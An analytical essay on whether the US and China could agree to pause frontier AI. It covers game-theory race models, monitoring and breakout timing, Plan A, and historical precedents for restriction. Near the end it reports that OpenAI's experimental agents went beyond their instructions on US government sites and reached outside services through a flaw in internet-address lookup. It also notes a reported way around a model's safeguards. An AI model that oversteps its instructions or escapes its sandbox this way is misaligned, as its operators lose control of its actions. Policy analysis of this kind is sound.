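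At 60 per cent, racing against a restrained rival yields only 40. Each country now prefers to hold back if the other does, but still prefers to race if the other races. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each country may still race out of fear that the other will. In this example, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 44 per cent likely to do the same. Carlsmith's illustration of two countries deciding whether to rush is also an assurance game, at least for governments that care mainly about survival.

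The dilemma becomes an assurance game when 100 × (1 − r) falls below 60, which happens once the risk r exceeds 40 per cent. That threshold depends on how much winning matters. If the winner got 70 and the loser 50, it would be about 14 per cent. So anyone who doubts that a lead in AI matters much should also expect restraint to be easier to arrange.

Both governments have to believe in the danger, however. If one puts the risk at 60 per cent and the other at 20, the second will race regardless. If the first knows this, it will race as well.

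Roussel and colleagues use a more detailed model, in which one country is ahead and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. They vary the size of the lead, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control and the uncertainty about who can build superintelligence. For some values both countries race, for others both pause, and for others the outcome depends on trust. There are also values for which the leader pauses, because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the other country races because it sees a chance to overtake. A race is hardest to avoid when the countries are nearly level.

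Roussel and colleagues concede that there is little room for a moratorium now, but argue that growing alarm is creating more. Most of their evidence is expert statements and Western opinion polls, which show what governments are being told but don't establish what they believe. Two of the seven researchers also work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. The financial news site Wallstreetcn reported that in September President Trump phoned a conference during a talk and called the whole idea of AI taking over a hoax. If he means this, he would expect to do better by continuing development whatever rivals did, as in a prisoner's dilemma, regardless of the true risk.

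### Racing with fewer precautions

Developers can also race with more care or less. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled that choice as follows:

1. Each of n teams has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions).
3. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety builds the first AI.
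4. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 in a disaster and 1 − e if another team's AI works. Here e measures enmity, and at e = 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A larger µ means skill counts for more relative to cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own.

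The calculation is simplest when no team knows its own skill or anyone else's. If one of n teams lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth s × e, where e is enmity. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en). If that figure exceeds 1, teams choose full safety. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), which rises with the number of teams and with enmity.

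The next table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to the case µ = 2, and gives the chance of disaster.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Going from two teams to five makes a disaster much more likely in every row, but it can make one slightly less likely when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal. At µ = 4 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7 per cent with two teams to 4.0 per cent with five, because only weak teams gamble in that case and a weak team seldom beats four others.

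In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, information about how far each team has got is dangerous because teams act on it. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate, and a team that knows a rival is close drops precautions to stay in front. The teams cannot make agreements, so they can use what they learn only to race. The result is therefore a better reason to worry about companies that publish their progress before agreeing on any limit than to oppose inspections, which would tell each country how far the other had got. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy gets in the way of trust, and they recommend building trust, merging projects and agreeing on common aims.

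The model also assumes that the first AI settles everything and that teams have no option to stop. It shows how competition can weaken precautions, but not how long a country could safely pause.

### How long a halted leader stays ahead

The economist Li Gan takes up that question. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers a leading country and a follower about six months behind. The follower does its own research and also picks up methods that the leader has already developed, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion is faster when the gap is wider, because there is more to copy:

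follower's speed = a + δG

Here a is the speed of the follower's own research, G is the gap in capability, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month.

If the leader halts, one might expect the follower to draw level in six months. But the closer it gets, the less it can copy. If its own research runs at a steady speed, it catches up after

ln(1 + u)/δ months, where u = δG/a at the moment of the halt.

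Suppose 80 per cent of the follower's progress comes from diffusion at first, which makes u about 4. The follower closes roughly 70 per cent of the gap in the first six months. By then it has slowed by more than half, so it needs another six months to close the remaining 30 per cent. The leader therefore stays ahead for about twelve months.

The AI Futures Project proposed a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about twelve months, though nobody has measured the catch-up time. Gan calculated how much of the follower's initial progress would have to come from diffusion for both figures to hold. The share is 94 per cent with a four-month lead and 58 per cent with an eight-month lead. In Gan's full model, where computing power grows and AI speeds up research, it is 81 per cent with a six-month lead.

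A leader can also slow down without halting. It keeps its lead as long as it progresses at least as fast as the follower's own research, which in Gan's example takes just under 1 per cent of the leader's computing power. But some ways of slowing down increase the risk. Gan assumes an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe if both countries race. If the leader alone pauses for twelve months and continues its safety research, the chance falls to 29 per cent. If the leader instead makes its researchers use models from some months earlier, which resembles Amodei's waiting period, the chance rises to 87 per cent. That rule slows the leader most towards the end, when the follower can catch up at the most dangerous stage.

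These results depend heavily on the assumption that the first country to finish makes the other's AI harmless too. If both countries instead keep going until they finish, the same twelve-month pause lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 per cent.

### Why growing compute can end an agreement

Gan then supposes that both countries agree to pause, and asks whether either would do better by cheating. In Gan's example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country and an open race is worth 1.0. If one country secretly advances while its rival keeps waiting, it gets 3.2 and the rival gets 0.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the agreement needs monitoring.

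Let m be the average number of times a month that inspectors would expose a secret advance, and w the number of months before it is too late to respond. The probability of exposing the cheat in time is 1 − e^(−mw). (Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and has nothing to do with enmity.) If they succeed, the other country restarts its programme and both are back in a race worth 1.0. Cheating does not pay as long as

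2.5 ≥ 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) + 3.2 × e^(−mw),

which requires mw to be at least 0.383. But monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will spend more on it than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. So m cannot exceed 1.5/27, or 0.0556. The agreement can hold only if countries will pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating:

0.383/w ≤ 0.0556, which means w ≥ 6.89 months.

At the start of the pause, the leader has twelve months to respond if the follower secretly advances, which is ample time. But the countries keep installing chips, and in Gan's example their computing power doubles every six months. A secret project that starts later in the pause therefore catches up faster, even though the visible gap has not changed.

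| Month in which cheating begins | Months until the follower catches up | Exposures per month needed to deter it | Most the countries would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.056 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 0.056 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 0.056 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 0.056 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.056 |

The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, the countries could still deter cheating, but the burden of doing so would outweigh the agreement's value to them.

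Better terms would make the agreement last longer. If both countries commit to the same amount of safety research and inspectors verify it, mutual restraint becomes safer and so more valuable. Gan assumes that this would lower the risk of catastrophe under the agreement from 10 to 6.8 per cent, and the agreement then lasts until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9. With monitoring at half the cost, it lasts until month 31.8, when the end of the planned 36-month pause is so near that a secret project could not catch up before the leader restarted anyway. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement cannot begin. If the leader needs two months to restart, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9.

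All these dates follow from assumed inputs. Gan states that no evidence shows how much governments value survival and control, and calls the dates conditional boundaries rather than estimates of how long a treaty would last. The more reliable result is that the time to respond shrinks if chips accumulate during a pause.

Deterrence in this model only makes cheating unprofitable on average. At the minimum level of monitoring, a secret advance would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. Even if both countries spent their whole gain on monitoring at the start of the pause, they would have only about a 49 per cent chance of exposing the follower in time. A government that wanted to be nearly sure of catching a cheat would need much cheaper monitoring or a much stronger fear of racing.

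Gan assumes a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe when one country advances alone. If that risk were above 34 per cent and the other numbers stayed the same, a secret advance would be worth less than mutual restraint, and the countries would be in an assurance game. But extreme danger can weaken an agreement, because it makes retaliation unattractive. When Gan uses the much higher risks from the AI Futures Project's scenario, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout by restarting. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

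Gan also assumes that the leader loses once the follower passes it, however briefly. But in the same example, a leader that waits the full 36 months before restarting still reaches the final stage first, in month 39.6. The clock therefore matters only if a temporary lead has lasting value, for instance because a country could use it to disable its rival's programme.

### Plan A and its five-year pause

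The most detailed proposal for a pause between the United States and China is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the two governments delay the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They reach an agreement in 2029, raise a common ceiling on AI capabilities, pause in 2035 at about the level of the best human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, AI systems at the permitted level work on alignment in closely guarded data centres.

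A five-year pause is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's main example and nearly twice as long as the 31.8 months that cheaper monitoring allows. Different inputs would give different dates, so this does not refute Plan A, but the plan needs cheaper monitoring, a larger gain from cooperation or a slower build-up of computing power than Gan assumes.

The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, is more hopeful in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The AI Futures Project expects the two governments to locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips and to control where new ones go. Alexander estimates that a country that trained a dangerous AI on only the hidden 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Gan's follower catches up much sooner because it breaks out with its whole national programme, which keeps growing. Gan's figure therefore fits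 better if a government uses its declared data centres for forbidden work as well as its hidden chips.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* focuses on the declared data centres. Total computing power in the scenario grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes runaway self-improvement about five times as fast. If the agreement broke down in 2033, a process that would have taken a year had there been no agreement could take two weeks. In 2040, it could take less than a day. Methods that researchers had published but nobody was allowed to use would add to this overhang.

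Under Plan A, each country would keep its data centres within its rival's reach, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, and each would destroy the other's if it detected a violation. Forethought doubts that governments could detect a violation and respond within days, and doubts even more that they would choose to. Nuclear powers hold their fire because they expect retaliation, but Plan A would require a government to attack despite expecting to lose its own data centres in return, along with the chip factories and much of the economy that had grown up around them.

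Forethought is broadly sympathetic to Plan A and agrees that AI progress will have to slow at some point, but it would start the other way round, by freezing the supply of chips and letting software improve slowly. In Gan's model, that would remove the cause of the shrinking response time. A government can also add chips later more easily than it can destroy chips its economy depends on. The drawback is that better methods leak to secret projects more easily than chips do. Another reason for adding computing power, as Plan A does, is that developers could then use large models whose reasoning people can read, and these are probably easier to keep safe. Forethought does not claim to know which approach is safer overall.

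### How an agreement would end

Most supporters of a pause between rivals do not want it to be permanent. *Introducing Plan A* gives several reasons. Arms control agreements tend to break down. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in 2026 after a suspension over Ukraine. During a long pause, training would also need ever fewer chips, and people would stay exposed to dangers that safe AI might reduce.

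*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys how arms and environmental agreements end. None sets conditions under which the whole treaty lapses once it has achieved its purpose. Their terms on ending mainly cover how a dissatisfied member may leave. An AI agreement needs both kinds of terms, since governments want to resume development once it is safe and will hesitate to join if they cannot leave.

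Finke recommends a fixed term, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely resuming development. Governments could then raise the limit on training compute in steps. A fixed term is easy to verify and has precedents, but developers who expect it to lapse can spend the last year preparing to race. Gan's model supports a fixed term because a follower has less to gain from a secret advance if the leader is going to restart soon anyway.

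Members could also withdraw early in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If a country outside the agreement obtained enough chips and began to build, members could give notice and resume work before it was ready. The clause would also let a member that wants to race leave legally, and governments may disagree about what counts as extraordinary. The United Nations still does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

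### What China would gain by agreeing

According to Alexander, China has two reasons to agree to Plan A. Its government shares some American worries about disruption and loss of control, and it is behind in AI, so an enforced tie would suit it. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, doubts that China shares these worries and, according to Sina, has said that nobody there talks about an AI doomsday. That is an exaggeration. Leading Chinese researchers signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, though their signatures do not commit the Chinese government.

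Chinese experts whom Qi interviewed for the *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, distrust American calls to slow down. They think the Americans who make these calls and those who refuse to stop both want to contain China and preserve American dominance, and they see Amodei's appeal as a way to protect the American lead. Their suspicion has some basis, since Amodei does want to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first.

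A pause that freezes the United States and China at their current levels would keep China behind. Plan A avoids this by publishing algorithms and letting China nearly catch up in computing power, but those terms alarm Americans. Forethought fears that if the agreement then collapsed, China could win the race and leave the world under a single dictator. It still thinks the plan lowers the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of such a dictatorship.

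Narrowing the gap would also make cheating harder to respond to. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of twelve, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The follower also has less to gain from restraint if the leader would get 55 per cent of the control after an open race instead of half, and the agreement then ends at month 10.8. Terms that attract China may therefore shorten the time to respond, but China has more reason to cheat if the terms leave it with little to gain.

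### How large the lead is, and whether it matters

Estimates of the American lead differ. Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI had estimated the open-weight gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Finke assumes that American models in general are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

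These figures are inexact measures of what a treaty would depend on. They compare released models, while the leading American companies keep stronger ones in-house. Good benchmark scores also do not show that a company could keep advancing by itself, which would matter after an American halt. Still, a three-month lead would leave little time. If diffusion supplied the same share of progress as before, Gan's simpler formula implies that the follower would catch up with a halted leader in about six months. The agreement needs 6.89 months, so under Gan's payoffs it could not begin.

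A small lead matters only if a country can turn it into a lasting advantage. Roussel and colleagues cite Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who dispute that winning the race would bring a decisive advantage. A new model does not immediately produce weapons or economic growth, and a rival three months behind will soon have much the same abilities. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* adds that Chinese developers are competing along other lines, because of both industry constraints and government policy. If that is right, an American pause would do less harm than Johnson fears.

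The argument is less convincing if AI takes over AI research. A three-month lead might then be worth years of progress at the old speed, and the leader could pull away before anyone caught up. But a country that wins by letting AI improve itself that fast also runs the greatest risk of losing control of it. Critics who think a short lead would be decisive therefore have to explain why gaining it this way would be safe.

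Huang denies that there is much danger. In Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*, he says that the United States should move as fast as it can without releasing unsafe products. He put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero, weeks after saying that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control, as Dina (2026) recalls in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*. His reasons, as reported by Wallstreetcn, are that earlier alarms proved false, such as the prediction that AI would replace radiologists within five years, and that companies can let AI improve itself in-house because they test the result before releasing it.

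Testing before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began during a test. Among the predictions Huang called wrong, the one that AI would write 90 per cent of code within a year was much closer to the truth than the one about radiologists, since models now write most of the code at the major AI companies. Huang has suggested that warnings about AI and hacking also serve as a sales pitch, according to Hsiao (2026) in *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs*. The same suspicion applies to Huang, whose company sells the chips that a slowdown would leave unsold. These objections are mainly about whether restrictions are necessary. A government that accepted them would have no reason to seek an agreement, even one that China was sure to keep.

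### What Trump and Xi agreed

Before the September 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) said that fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda. After the summit, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

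The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but did not describe any. China said both countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). Bessent announced more specifically that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. But *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) noted that neither government put this in a written statement after the talks.

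The governments have not announced a limit on training, a count of chips or a right to inspect each other's data centres. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, a dialogue will do little by itself, because each would still gain by cheating. It could do more in an assurance game, because a government that reports its own accidents gives its rival some evidence that it takes the danger seriously, and the rival then has less reason to race out of fear.

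## What happened to restrictions that were tried

Some critics would expect even a strict treaty signed by Trump and Xi to fail, because they think no society can hold back a sufficiently useful technology. If they are right, q is close to zero for any restriction that matters, however well governments define and police it. Governments, scientists and companies have tried enough restrictions to test this claim roughly.

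### The case for inevitability

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the strongest version of the claim in *The future of AI is already written*. They run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate every job. They compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way.

Their argument starts from the claim that each invention depends on earlier ones, and that once those exist, several people tend to arrive at the next independently. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The sociologist Robert Merton thought this was the normal pattern in science, and that it was one-off discoveries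 that needed explaining. Kelly (2010) takes such coincidences to suggest that if history ran again, much the same inventions would appear in much the same order. Societies with no contact also developed similar things. The Spaniards who reached Mexico in 1519 found irrigation, currency, street grids and a standing army.

Economic incentives undermine restrictions on technology. Catholic monarchs censored the printing press but failed to stop Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption and gave up within five years, as the software spread over the internet.

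Barnett and colleagues address the obvious exceptions, nuclear power and human cloning. They say countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job, and that cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage, so a single generation of restraint proves little. They think the proper test is a technology with quick, large and irreplaceable benefits, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite efforts to stop them. They argue that machines could in principle do any task, so a country that refused AI would soon fall far behind.

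This is a serious argument, but simultaneous invention supports only part of it. The telephone would have arrived without Bell, so no single inventor was indispensable. But nobody was trying to stop both Bell and Gray. Simultaneous invention suggests that a company or country that stops alone will achieve little, but it is little evidence against a limit that applies to everyone capable of the work. One of the essay's own examples supports the case for restrictions. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it. If abilities follow computing power that closely, limiting chips should delay them.

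The treatment of exceptions also risks becoming circular. If every technology that people give up is judged not to have been valuable enough, no case could count against the thesis. Nuclear weapons are a fair test, but the result is mixed. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and nine have them today. Restraint therefore did a great deal to limit which countries got the bomb, but it did not prevent the bomb from existing. A similar result for AI would not reassure anyone who thinks a single uncontrolled superintelligence is enough to cause a catastrophe.

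Barnett and colleagues argue that humanity cannot forgo a transformative technology altogether, but they concede that governments may be able to delay it or regulate its use. Most supporters of restriction want a delay of months or years, so they could accept this thesis and still ask for a pause.

### Grace's reply

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) disputes the assumption that slowing a technology is futile and extreme. Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, noticed that people worried about extinction were willing to try to design a superintelligence that is perfectly good, but thought it delusional to ask anyone to stop building a dangerous one.

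Grace's main evidence is a list of valuable technologies that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food, gene drives, geoengineering and human cloning. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Economic pressure to develop a technology can also be weak even when nobody is resisting it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, at a time when bacterial disease was killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

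As Grace says, the list is a set of guesses about economic value, and some entries fit the exceptions that Barnett and colleagues allow. Nuclear power has substitutes, and Grace wonders whether biological and chemical weapons are useful at all. The vaccine is harder to fit into those exceptions. It also shows that a restriction that holds for thirty years can lead to a great many deaths. The vaccine is evidence for a higher q and a higher C in the inequality.

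Grace also identifies a habit of treating any nonzero force as unlimited, so that a delay that cannot last forever counts as no delay. *Technocalvinism* (Drago, 2025), a response to the Mechanize essay, likewise rejects total determinism and argues that people can choose to develop some technologies before others. If so, a temporary limit could have a lasting effect, because safeguards might be ready before the systems that need them.

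### Five earlier restrictions

Lists of successes and failures prove little when each side picks its own examples. The table assesses five well-known restrictions on the same points and includes frontier AI for comparison.

| Restriction | Who could do it | How visible it was | What it was worth | How long the limit lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974–75 | A small number of specialised laboratories | Low, apart from publications and grant applications | A great deal to science, and soon to industry | About seven months, followed by rules that regulators gradually relaxed |
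| Bans on heritable human gene editing | Many laboratories and fertility clinics | Low until a child is born | Little so far, since embryo screening prevents many of the same diseases | Still in force, with one known breach |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | A handful of governments | Very high | A lot, but underground tests were a good substitute | Still in force, though France and China stayed out |
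| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Any country with a modern drug industry | Very low | Doubtful for a country with nuclear weapons | Still in force, but the Soviet Union cheated until about 1992 |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | A limited number of chemical companies | Fairly high, through air samples | A large market, but with substitutes | Still in force, with occasional breaches |
| Frontier AI | A few companies, and more as methods improve | High for the largest data centres, low for research | Very high, with quick returns and no close substitute | |

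The recombinant DNA case most closely resembles what AI researchers have proposed for themselves. In July 1974, a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments, such as putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. As far as anyone knows, everyone complied. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with rules that matched the precautions to the estimated danger. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, made its version of the rules a condition of funding in 1976 and loosened them as the experiments proved safe. This history is evidence against the fear that every pause becomes permanent.

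In AI, too, the people closest to the work warned of the dangers before any disaster, and few groups were at the frontier. But Berg's colleagues relied mostly on public grants, so one agency could enforce the rules by withholding money, while AI companies have private investors who expect a return. The biologists also paused only some of their experiments, and only briefly.

The norm against heritable gene editing shows how well a norm can hold with little formal coordination between countries. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genomes he had edited as embryos. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Embryo editing, like AI research, is hard for outsiders to detect, and nobody outside He's circle stopped the experiment in time. But the incentive to edit embryos is weaker, because a country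 that does so waits decades for any benefit, while a company that trains a better AI model can sell it within months. Another difference from AI is that the damage from He's breach was confined to a few children.

Nuclear testing is a better guide to how restrictions work between rivals. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in 1958 without a treaty. In September 1961 the Soviet Union abruptly resumed, and the next month it exploded the largest bomb in history. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks but needed until April 1962 to begin a new series in the atmosphere. An informal pause can therefore give an advantage to whoever prepares to end it. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty lasted longer, partly because fallout made atmospheric tests detectable and partly because the treaty allowed underground tests. The United States carried out more tests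 after signing than before. The treaty reduced fallout but did not end the arms race. AI developers are also rivals, and their largest training runs are somewhat visible. A law that controlled only the release of models might likewise reduce the public's exposure to them while the race to develop them continued.

The Biological Weapons Convention is the most worrying precedent. It has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union began expanding its secret biological weapons programme at about the time it joined. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people, many in laboratories with a civilian cover. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, whose deaths Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. The scale of the programme became clear only after the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it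 in 1992. Ken Alibek, another senior scientist, said he had believed the Americans were cheating too until he toured their sites in 1991.

AI research shares the features that made this possible. Forbidden work can look like permitted work and fit in an ordinary building. But inspectors can count the chips used for frontier training, so this precedent is strongest as an objection to a ban on ideas or a treaty without inspections.

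The Montreal Protocol, under which governments phased out the CFCs that damage the ozone layer, is the most successful of the five. Every member of the United Nations has joined. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so refusing to join brought little advantage, and richer members paid poorer ones to adapt. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. Supply is concentrated in AI too, and governments could restrict access to advanced chips for countries that stay out of an agreement, as they did with CFCs. But air sampling can't detect a training run as it can CFC emissions, and, as Sotala and Yampolskiy pointed out, CFCs had reasonable substitutes.

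Five cases are too few to yield a probability, but in the four limits that remain in force, people either gave up something of doubtful value or had a substitute that worked nearly as well. This supports the distinction Barnett and colleagues draw. The one restriction on highly valuable work without a substitute was short and narrow. These cases therefore support a brief pause on AI more than a ban lasting decades. Leaving people a substitute can improve a restriction's chances of success, and most current proposals do this by allowing existing models to stay in use.

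### What companies promised and did

In a 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to pause for about as long as the biologists had in 1974. No leading laboratory agreed. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, its next large model, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched the AI company xAI in July. The crucial difference may be that Berg and his colleagues promised in 1974 to stop their own experiments, while most of the people who signed the 2023 letter were asking others to stop and could not penalize them for refusing. The public appeal was not enough, but its failure does not show what would have happened if a government had ordered the same pause.

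That September, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *TIME* it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

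Anthropic (2026) gave a longer explanation, which had three parts:

- The thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. A laboratory trial took so long that stronger models were available by the time it finished.
- Governments had become more interested in competitiveness and growth than in safety.
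- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. The research organisation RAND had described the highest standard of security for model weights, meant to stop the most capable states, as "currently not possible".

Anthropic says the old policy pushed it to build better filters to block help with biological and chemical weapons, which it switched on in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the policy's introduction, and several governments later required companies to publish such frameworks. Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments, and grades its own progress toward them. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months.

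Anthropic dropped the part of its policy that could have made it fall behind competitors. It rewrote the policy before reaching the higher levels, so nobody learned whether it would have paused. The episode is good evidence that a promise is weak if the company that makes it can also withdraw it. It is weaker evidence about binding rules, since Anthropic's complaint about competitors would be much weaker if they had to stop too.

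OpenAI, by contrast, stopped some of its work without having promised to. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI wanted time to secure its research systems after the attack on Hugging Face. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer, and many other jobs waited until engineers moved them to safer environments. OpenAI says the work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring also requires about a fifth as much computing power as the model use it covers.

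Despite the new defences, OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in September, after disclosing that agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again. *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (Radar Digital, 2026) adds that experimental models had reached outside services through a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. In the meantime, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

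These pauses refute the claim that a leading company cannot stop while its rivals carry on, but they do not show that it could stop for long. OpenAI chose what to halt and when to resume, and both pauses ended within two weeks. OpenAI was also short of computing power that month. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan to save capacity for existing ones. Halting training frees chips for customers, which may have made the second pause easier.

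### What governments ordered and postponed

The most abrupt restriction so far came from the US government, which ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic immediately disabled both models for all customers, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says this was the only way to be sure of complying. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

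The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards, but in the demonstration it reviewed, the model had found only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. The company argued that no developer can yet make a model impossible to misuse, so the same standard would halt nearly every new model release. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a fair and transparent process set out in law. The administration had lifted the restrictions by 1 July, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

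So a government can take a frontier model out of use within a day, at least when the company is under its jurisdiction and keeps the weights on its own servers. This raises q for limits on deployment, but it is much weaker evidence about limits on development, because Anthropic had already trained both models and the order did not tell it to stop training others. If Anthropic's account is right, the order also imposed a heavy burden for little reduction in risk.

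The European Union made binding rules and then delayed some of them. The AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and the first of these were due to apply in August 2026. An amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed the requirements to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission had argued that the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready.

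Critics can fairly cite the delay as evidence that lawmakers back down or write rules before anyone knows how to follow them. But the high-risk duties mostly concern how people use AI rather than how capable it may become. The EU did not postpone its powers over general-purpose models. Since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their developers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The amendment that delayed the high-risk duties also banned apps that make fake nude images of people.

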